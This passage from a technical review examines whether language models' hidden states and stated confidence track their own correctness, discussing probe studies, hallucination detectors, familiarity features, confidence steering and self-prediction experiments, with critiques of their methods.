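On the full test sets, there was no reliable gap between self-probes and the best peer probes. Gemma's self-probe beat the best peer by about 0.02 on the three factual datasets, but Gemma's states also predicted the other models' errors very well, so Gemma may just be good at encoding questions. The self-probes of Llama and Qwen roughly tied with the best peer or fell slightly behind. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder about as large as the targets, came close to the self-probes on factual questions and matched them in mathematics, much better than one would expect from the sBERT results.

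The target and peer models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics problems. The researchers therefore rescored the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. This left between 1,588 and 2,320 of TriviaQA's 10,000 questions, depending on the pair.

On these disagreements, the self-probes beat the peer probes for all three models on all three factual datasets. More complex probes (small neural networks) gave the same result. When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another peer, the self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine leads remained statistically significant. Qwen-3-32B's self-probe led by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA but had no lead on Mintaka.

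The factual gap also depended on the layer. It was near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and then grew. The researchers suggest this happens because each model gradually retrieves facts from its own memory. They also found that the names and nouns in a question were enough to recover much of a self-probe's performance on factual datasets.

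Mathematics showed no such gap. On MATH the difference stayed close to zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the peer probes usually did better. The researchers conclude that the structure of a problem determines its difficulty, so a probe on another model can estimate it as well as a probe on the target can. The format may also matter, because the models could write up to 2,048 tokens to solve a mathematics problem but only 32 for a factual answer, so much of what decided success in mathematics happened after the probe's reading. GSM1K also had only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair, too few for a precise AUROC.

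### A gap from an empty state

The test on disagreements has a problem, because selecting these questions turns the peer's knowledge against the peer probe. An invented example shows how. Two models answer 1,000 questions, each gets half of them right, and they agree on 80%. The peer's hidden state reveals perfectly whether the peer will be right, while the target's state reveals nothing about the target. The peer probe learns to predict that the target will be right whenever the peer will be:

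| Target | Peer | Questions | Peer probe's prediction for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 400 | right |
| wrong | wrong | 400 | wrong |
| right | wrong | 100 | wrong |
| wrong | right | 100 | right |

Over all 1,000 questions, the peer probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and the self-probe 0.5. But on the 200 disagreements, every prediction of the peer probe is wrong, so its AUROC is 0. The self-probe's AUROC is still 0.5, so it looks better than the peer probe even though the target's state contains no information about its errors.

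A much weaker version of this effect would be enough to produce the reported gaps. Suppose information about the questions lets both probes reach 0.55 on the disagreements. If the peer's state also contains a weak signal of its own success, the reversal might lower the peer probe to 0.53. The self-probe would then lead by 0.02, even though it had no information about what the target knows.

The researchers recognised that the two models' labels are exact opposites on the questions where they disagree. They didn't retrain the probes on only those questions, because a peer probe could have learned to predict the reverse of the peer's result. In the example, retraining would raise the peer probe's AUROC from 0 to 1. But when the probes are trained on all the questions and tested on the disagreements, the opposite labels still lower the peer probe's score.

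A fairer test would hold the peer's result fixed. Experimenters could split the questions into those the peer got right and those it got wrong, then check within each group which probe better separates the target's successes from its failures. In the example, the peer probe gives every question in a group the same score, so both probes have an AUROC of 0.5 and the false advantage disappears.

*Masked by Consensus* answers a related objection about distribution shift, a change in the kind of data between training and testing. Questions on which the models disagree are often near the limit of what both know, and hidden states might look different on such questions in a way that happens to favour self-probes. The researchers reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the peer probes' performance fell more and the self-probes kept a consistent advantage.

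That is a reasonable reply to the claim about difficulty, but it doesn't answer the selection problem, because selection also predicts that peer probes will lose more. In the example, the peer probe falls from 0.80 to 0 while the self-probe stays at 0.5. The gap grows in later layers, but that doesn't rule out selection either. The peer's state would presumably also encode its own success more clearly there, which would strengthen the reversal.

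The gap is still evidence that at least one of the two models has self-knowledge. Even in the example, the peer's state reveals the peer's own correctness. If neither model's state contained information about its own correctness, and both encoded the questions equally well, the two probes would perform equally well. But the self-probe did better on factual questions in every pairing of the three models, whichever was the target. By this reasoning, at most one of the three can lack information about its own correctness.

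A general difference in reading ability wouldn't explain these results, because the better reader's state would predict both models' errors better. A difference limited to certain subjects might explain them. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about sport could distinguish sports questions more finely than its peer without having any internal record of which ones it can answer.

### How well the probes did on disagreements

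A gap of 0.02 could separate two good probes or two nearly useless ones. The paper gives each gap both in AUROC and as a percentage of the distance between the best peer's score and a perfect 1. Those two numbers are enough to recover the scores themselves:

best peer's AUROC = 1 − gap / percentage

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of the best peer's score, so the peer scored about 0.50 (0.034 / 0.068) and the self-probe about 0.53. The last two columns of the table were calculated this way and could be off by about 0.025 because of rounding. All the figures are from the version that includes Qwen-3-32B as a peer.

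| Target | Dataset | Gap, all questions | Gap, disagreements | Self-probe on disagreements | Best peer on disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Mintaka | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HotpotQA | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mintaka | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
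| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | −0.012 | 0.020 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mintaka | −0.005 | 0.016 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | −0.007 | 0.015 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The self-probes scored between 0.50 and 0.57, close to chance. On the full test sets, the same calculation gives roughly 0.73 to 0.81 for both kinds of probe. The paper reports a factual advantage of "~5%", which is a percentage of the distance to a perfect score. The average gap in the table is only 0.022 AUROC.

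Averaging over layers lowers these numbers, since the early layers contribute little. In the paper's best-layer results, the gaps for the three main models range from 0.030 to 0.081, and the calculated self-probe scores range from 0.53 to 0.59. Even at the best layer, the probe ranks the right answer below the wrong one in at least 40% of pairs.

Low scores on these questions don't prove that the models have little self-knowledge overall. The researchers expected a drop because models disagree most where they are uncertain. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a slight difference decides which one it writes, and even a good internal estimate of its chances would be little help in predicting whether its answer is correct.

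Keeping only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong also removes most of the help that a probe normally gets from general difficulty. The correct and incorrect labels are reversed between the two models, so a detector that judged only difficulty and scored 0.60 for one would score 0.40 for the other. The MATH results resemble this pattern, with calculated self-probe scores of about 0.66 for Gemma and 0.38 for Llama. In each case, the best peer scores close behind or slightly ahead.

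### Checking text against a source

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests probes on an observer, a model that did not write the response being checked. The observer reads the source material, the question and the finished response, and a probe on its hidden states predicts whether the response contains anything that the source doesn't support. On RAGTruth, probes on four observers had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894 for responses written by six different models. Leaving one of those six models' responses out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

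*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, 2026) tested seven reader models on text from other models. The largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest, but their AUROCs differed by only 2.3 percentage points. The 3B Llama model beat the 8B one on RAGTruth.

These detectors check a text against its source, which is a different task from predicting hallucinations. If a source gives a shop's closing time as nine and a summary gives it as ten, anyone who reads both can find the error. It doesn't matter whether the generator knew the right time, because the label depends only on whether the two texts agree. By contrast, predicting whether Llama will remember a film's director, before it has written anything, depends on what Llama has stored. An observer's success at checking texts is therefore no evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

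The observer results also don't show how much the generator's own states would add, because Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on those states for comparison. Their test of leaving out a generator measured only whether the observer needed examples of that generator's writing. Their pooled scores are also higher partly because some generators and tasks produce hallucinations more often than others. For the best observer, the AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.857 when each generator is scored separately and the results are averaged.

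*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares a model's reading of its own text with other models' readings. The task was to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers, without a source to check against. The researchers built a detector from each of five models by training a probe and slightly adjusting the model. When they applied a detector to another model's text, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score. Larger models made better detectors, and text from smaller models was easier to check. The larger models' advantage fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation for Qwen's success, since a model that knows more facts can recognise more false claims.

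*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an even worse result for the generator's own states. Linear probes on them had AUROCs of 0.543 to 0.574, and a more complex network that tracked the states over time reached 0.631 to 0.637. A detector that did not use the generator's states scored 0.770 to 0.833. Adding the states to that detector lowered its score to between 0.748 and 0.793.

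A weak probe can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model does not "know" it is hallucinating. The states came from four layers and contained 16,384 numbers. The drop in the combined detector's performance suggests that it had trouble learning from so many inputs, so it may also have missed information in the states.

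## What do the internal signals track?

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, since Obama was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how a detector can miss an error. A detector that tracks difficulty would predict a right answer because the question is easy. So would one that tracks familiarity, because the training data contains a great deal about Obama, and one that tracks recall, because the model is recalling a strong learned association between Obama and Chicago. Only a detector that tracks correctness would predict the error.

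Difficulty, familiarity, recall and correctness are usually correlated, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of them a probe is using. To find out, experimenters need cases where the usual correlations don't hold.

### Difficulty

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* controls for question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Its model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question is an artificial logic puzzle that lists facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

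The probe read only the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. An earlier version of the test cut each response at its "final answer" line, but 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe might only have been detecting a finished answer.

Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. But prompt length and the number of proof steps together reached 0.686 without any hidden states. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, token confidence combined with six simple facts about the question scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. One of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question, but the hidden states also contained that information.

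The probe ordered 74% of 73 within-question pairs correctly, so it wasn't relying on difficulty alone. But a text classifier did about as well, and the probe succeeded mainly in pairs where the wrong response stated its answer sooner. Answering sooner may predict an error, but it doesn't show what the model knows.

This evidence is narrow. The 73 pairs come from only 43 questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 83%. The probe correctly ordered 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on a sibling model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The confidence intervals for both results include 50%, the rate expected by chance, so the within-question result so far holds for only one model on one kind of puzzle.

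This design doesn't work for hidden states from before the model's first word. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* instead measures difficulty separately. It uses about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition for secondary school students, each with a difficulty score estimated from the students' results. The researchers also had each model attempt every problem several times and recorded its success rate. They trained one probe to predict the human difficulty score and another to predict the model's success rate, both from hidden states before the answer. As a baseline, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the problem.

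The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words | Own success, probe | Own success, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
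| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The hidden states clearly contain a lot of information about what students find hard. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found the same, with a correlation of up to 0.88 on competition problems but only 0.58 on a version of GSM8K whose difficulty scores came from language models' attempts. Much of a probe's success at predicting errors could therefore come from detecting general difficulty.

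But human difficulty can't be the whole explanation. At every reasoning setting, the probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results was better than the students' difficulty scores at predicting whether the model's most common answer would be right. The probes also beat the word classifier by a wider margin when predicting the model's own success (0.15 to 0.19) than when predicting human difficulty (0.09 to 0.15). The probes could still be tracking a kind of difficulty that language models share with each other but not with students.

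The lower correlations for the model's own success are hard to interpret because the labels are noisier. GPT-OSS had only five attempts at each problem, so its measured success rate could take only six values. Still, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 with longer reasoning, which fits the idea that more of the outcome then depends on what happens while the model is writing.

### Features for known and unknown names

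For factual questions, familiarity is a more specific explanation than difficulty. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of Google models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary is called a feature, and a feature is active in a hidden state if the sum includes it.

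The researchers asked Gemma for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the names in between. For each feature they calculated

separation = (share of known names where it is active) − (share of unknown names where it is active)

and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. They then looked for features that worked on all four kinds of name, ranking each by its worst separation across the four.

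The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed the hidden states while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was processing a question. With *d* as the feature's vector and *α* as the size of the push,

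new state = old state + *α* × *d*

This is called steering. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model first declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the known-name feature was added. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

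The pushes were about twice as long as the hidden state, so they don't show how much the features matter in normal use. A removal test is more informative. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that nothing could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

The features also influence recall. Gemma's attention heads move information between positions in the text, and some carry facts from a name to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the model knew it well. The effect on explicit reports was smaller. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with either feature moved its answer in the expected direction, but adding the known-name feature to unknown names moved it only slightly.

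These features are about the name, not the fact in question. A hidden state depends only on the words up to its position, so in "When was the player LeBron James born?", the state at "James" would be the same if the last word were "drafted". A feature at that position can reflect whether the model has learned about James, but not whether it has learned his date of birth. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this kind of awareness may be specific to factual recall and need not imply other forms of self-knowledge.

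In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, the best feature found at the end of the question, where the model has read all of it, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on passages about a fire whose cause is under investigation or a patient whose condition the hospital has not disclosed. It seems to represent the general idea of something being unknown, which the model may apply to its own knowledge.

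A probe that seems to detect whether a model knows an answer may only be detecting whether the question is about a recent event. If a dataset combines easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ended, almost all the wrong answers will concern recent events. A probe can then predict most errors from a date such as 2025. Kazei guards against this by including obscure older questions, which the model gets wrong even though the facts were probably in its training data, and by testing the probe on older questions alone.

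### What remains when only names and nouns are left

*Masked by Consensus*, which found that self-probes beat peer probes on factual questions where the models disagreed, also tests how much of a probe's success comes from the things a question mentions. The researchers extracted the names and nouns from each question and listed them after the words "This text discusses". They gave the model this sentence and trained a probe on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

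The share of the original performance that this recovers is

share recovered = (AUROC with names and nouns − 0.5) / (AUROC with the full question − 0.5)

| Dataset | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Mintaka | 53.7% |
| HotpotQA | 73.5% |
| TriviaQA | 75.0% |
| MATH | 75.6% |
| GSM1K | about none |

For a probe with an AUROC of 0.76 on full TriviaQA questions, names and nouns alone would give about 0.70, so most of the factual signal doesn't require the model to read a properly formed question.

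This doesn't make the signal a dataset shortcut, because the stripped text still went through the model that would answer, and the hidden states could reflect what that model had learned about each name. The result also doesn't isolate familiarity with names, because nouns such as "capital" or "director" often reveal both the topic and which fact is being requested. The figures are therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how much familiarity with the names contributes to the part of the signal recovered.

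Mintaka's lower figure may come from its mixture of question types. Llama-3-8B does much worse on Mintaka's numerical questions than on its yes-or-no questions, but stripping a question to names and nouns removes phrases such as "how many" that help tell the two types apart. In the MATH problems, words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic and so the likely difficulty. GSM1K's problems are about savings accounts and dollar amounts, which indicate almost nothing about how hard the calculation is, and the stripped probe scored about 0.49 on them.

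### Where a trivia-trained probe works

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes only on trivia, and these show a similar pattern when tested on other kinds of question. The comparison text detector, also trained only on trivia, used question vectors from an OpenAI text encoder. The table averages the published AUROCs over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text detector |
|---|---|---|
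| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text detector had presumably learned which kinds of trivia questions each model gets wrong, which helped little with questions about cities, sums and birth years. The probe must have picked up something more general, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take to be a real signal of the model's competence.

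Familiarity would explain much of where that signal works. The probe does well on questions such as which country Hungerford is in, where the answer depends on whether the training text covered Hungerford. A typical medal question is who won the men's team gymnastics in 1948. The training text will have covered gymnastics, the Olympics and 1948 at length, but the model may still not have learned the winner, so familiarity with those topics is less useful. On GSM8K, where the names and objects are all ordinary, the probe is close to chance. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the probe's success on sums, unless small numbers are both more common in the training text and easier to add.

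The researchers also trained a separate direction on each dataset. Most directions from the smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to each other, so they had little in common. The exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people, which were also closer to the trivia direction. The researchers suggest that some of the other directions capture cues specific to their dataset rather than correctness itself. The trivia probe failed on GSM8K, but probes trained on GSM8K could predict success there. The model therefore has a signal that predicts success at multi-step arithmetic, but it differs from the one that predicts success at recalling facts.

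The most extreme scores for birth-year questions also seem to reflect familiarity. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the lowest-scoring were about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave 1892 instead of 1882 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. These are only a few examples from the ends of the range, but they fit what we would expect if the probe responds to how familiar the person is to the model rather than to whether the year is correct.

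### Errors that look like recall

A model can also recall something about the right subject and still be wrong, as in the Obama example. Cheang and colleagues tested how well probes detect such errors. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, using 12,293 prompts built from the Wikidata database.

They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. To do this, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated, meaning it drew on something the model had learned about that person. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

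The next table shows how well different detectors separated Llama's correct answers from each kind of error. The hidden states come from before the answer.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
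| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detect unassociated errors very well and associated ones poorly. The same is true for Mistral, where the best probe scores 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true.

Their explanation is that when the model knows little about a person, little information travels from the name to the end of the prompt. The states there depend mostly on the prompt's wording, so they are similar for different people and form a cluster that a probe can easily find. For right answers and associated errors, a lot of information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, and the states spread out and overlap.

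An ordinary AUROC would hide this weakness because only 16% of Llama's errors were associated. A detector that caught every unassociated error but performed at chance on associated ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 0.92. Associated errors made up a larger share of the errors about well-known people, rising from about 1% for people with the fewest page views to 29% for those with the most.

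Refusal training had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals didn't separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors only to 33%.

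The study's sorting method partly builds in the result. Associated errors are defined as wrong answers that depend on the name more than the average right answer does. Errors selected for resembling right answers on one internal measure will tend to resemble them on related measures too. The researchers acknowledge this for their attention results, and note that changing the states at the name and at the end of the prompt had similar effects on right answers and associated errors. This offers some reassurance, but those states are closely connected to the attention used for sorting. The study establishes that a sizeable group of errors is hard to detect from internal signals, but how sharply that group is separated from other errors depends on the threshold.

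Page views, a count of visits to a web page, use no information from Llama but detect unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, only 0.06 below the best probe. On associated errors, the best probe's AUROC is lower, at 0.69, but its lead over page views is larger, at 0.21. Part of that lead could come from the type of question, since page views can't distinguish a question about a spouse from one about a birth date. Still, 0.69 is better than chance, so the probe may also pick up some information about correctness beyond recall.

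### When the model endorses a wrong answer

Another way to separate correctness from the model's own view is to ask the model to judge its answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer each question eight times, then kept one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't explain the results. The study tests detection rather than prediction, because it takes the hidden states from the end of the answer.

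In a separate prompt, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct and kept only the pairs where it was fairly sure both times. The informative cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. A direction should score the rejected right answers higher if it tracks correctness, and the accepted wrong answers higher if it tracks the model's own judgement.

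Lu trained each direction on correctness labels alone, using either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction followed the model's judgement, scoring the wrong answer the model endorsed above the right answer it rejected in 57% to 87% of pairs.

These conflict cases are a severe test because they include only questions where the model's judgement is mistaken. Suppose a probe detects only endorsement, and the model endorses 80% of its right answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. The probe would have an AUROC of 0.80 on all answers and 0 on the conflicts. A low score on the conflicts therefore shows that endorsement influences the direction more than correctness does, but not that the hidden states lack information about correctness.

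Lu also tried to separate endorsement from correctness by computing a direction for each. The endorsement direction was the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, with correctness held fixed. The correctness direction was the average difference between right and wrong answers, with endorsement held fixed. The endorsement direction transferred to the other subject every time, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928, but the correctness direction scored below 0.5, or chance, every time. This is probably because the two directions overlap, so the correctness direction also picks up the stronger endorsement signal. Taking differences between averages is a very simple method, and a better-fitted probe might separate the two.

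*Inside-Out* (2025) provides evidence that hidden states contain some information about correctness that the model's answers don't reveal. It had models generate 1,000 answers to each question and trained a probe to score question-and-answer pairs. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe scored it above every wrong one. If the probe had only detected what the model was inclined to recall, it should have favoured the wrong answers that the model kept giving. Some of these cases may be luck. If the model produced only four different wrong answers, a random score would put the true one first a fifth of the time. The probe was also given the true answer to score, and recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

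### Knowing that one knows

Which names a model recognises depends on the text it was trained on, so a probe that detects familiarity can be detecting something about that particular model. But fame predicts which names most models will recognise, which is why even a crude measure like page views does so well.

Even a perfect familiarity signal wouldn't show that a model knows that it knows the answer, because familiarity concerns the subject of the question. Mistral was familiar with A. A. Milne but still got his birth year wrong. Recall comes closer because it concerns what the model has retrieved for the question. But a model asked for Obama's birthplace could retrieve something about him without retrieving his birthplace.

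Self-knowledge requires a signal that is specific to the fact in question and depends on how well the model has learned it, but the signal can sometimes be wrong. It should differ between a birthplace the model has learned well and a city that merely often appears alongside the person's name. Requiring an infallible signal would be too strict, since people don't have one either. They judge what they know partly by how familiar a question feels, and they can be sure of a date they misremember because they can't compare a memory with the world just by looking inward.

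By that standard, recall is much better evidence of ignorance than of knowledge. Llama answered only 29% of Cheang and colleagues' prompts correctly. A detector that removed every unassociated error and nothing else would raise accuracy on the remaining answers to 71%, a great improvement for users. But the other 29% would still be wrong, and catching those errors would require the model to distinguish facts it has learned from associations it has learned. The best probe's AUROC on that distinction was 0.69.

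## Does a detector's success show that the model itself knows?

A probe detected Llama's associated errors with an AUROC of 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information about those errors. But Llama never runs the probe and may not use that information. A blood test can similarly reveal an iron deficiency that the patient doesn't know about.

To show that a model uses the information a detector finds, experimenters have to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. If they want to show that the model can also report the information, they have to ask the model and compare its reply with what an outsider could have worked out.

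### Does confidence make a model abstain?

When Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma towards and away from refusing, the vectors they added were about twice as long as the hidden state. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used much smaller vectors to test the role of confidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model first had to pick an answer, and they measured its confidence as the probability it gave that answer, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

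GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. With the fifth option available, it abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a small gain for skipping more than half the questions. If its answers to the rest did not change between rounds, its first-round answers were correct on about 60% of the questions it later declined.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline much better than any of the alternatives did. These included a summary of the question's meaning from a text encoder and GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the options in different orders. In a statistical model with all the predictors, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. The question summary had only ten numbers, so it was a weak question-only baseline, but the success rate is a demanding control. Confidence's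 advantage over the success rate means that abstention followed GPT-4o's confidence on a particular run more than its general ability to answer the question.

The causal test required access to hidden states, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B:

1. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. For each one they calculated a margin, its confidence in the best answer minus its confidence in abstaining.
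2. They averaged the hidden states for 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector.
3. They added or subtracted this vector while Gemma processed 500 other questions. The push was never more than 6% of the hidden state's usual length.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma had correctly answered all 50 questions used to build the vector, so the vector can't just be a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones.

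A weakness of the design is that the margin includes the probability of the abstain option. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was the most probable. The vector might therefore change the choice directly, rather than change a state of confidence that influences the choice. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to confidence moving from abstaining to the real answers, but that movement is almost the same as the decision. However, the two groups of questions differed more in confidence in the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27), so the vector probably contains more than a tendency to pick the abstain option.

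The confidence that governs abstention also seems only weakly related to correctness. From one extreme of steering to the other, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that the extra answers were right about 51% of the time, not much less often than those Gemma gave when most cautious. A probe on the state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers accounted for confidence, the remaining information about correctness did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). They conclude that confidence, not privileged access to correctness, drives abstention.

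How much a model uses its confidence also depends on the prompt. In a final experiment, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but far too readily: when it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They had left Llama 3.1 70B out of the study because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

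### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model can also state its confidence in words, and Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined what such statements predict. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between committing to it and replying "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

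gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

Across four models and two datasets, ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.65. They predicted abstention better, with a median AUROC gap of 0.13. Confidence based on token probabilities predicted correctness better than the verbal ratings did, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, and its median gap was only 0.02.

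Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness for a trivial reason. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below some cutoff, that confidence will predict abstention perfectly, no matter how poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed everything that stated confidence had in common with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. So part of a model's stated confidence reflects its tendency to answer rather than abstain, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

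The hidden states fit this interpretation. Right after Gemma answered, they predicted whether it would later abstain. The direction that predicted abstention was nearly at right angles to the one for correctness. Shifting Gemma 4's hidden states along a direction derived from its stated confidence changed how often it abstained. Because that direction came from a stage with no option to abstain, this experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier one.

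Lu similarly found that probes tracked whether a model endorsed an answer, even when they were trained to predict correctness. The strongest evidence that models use an internal signal is therefore for a signal that would miss many confident mistakes.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than an equally trained peer does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on other behaviour by asking models about answers they would give. For example, suppose a model would answer "Togo" when asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The correct reply is "o", which the model must give without writing out any reasoning.

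Models predicted their own behaviour poorly without fine-tuning, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained other models on the same examples and tested them all on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

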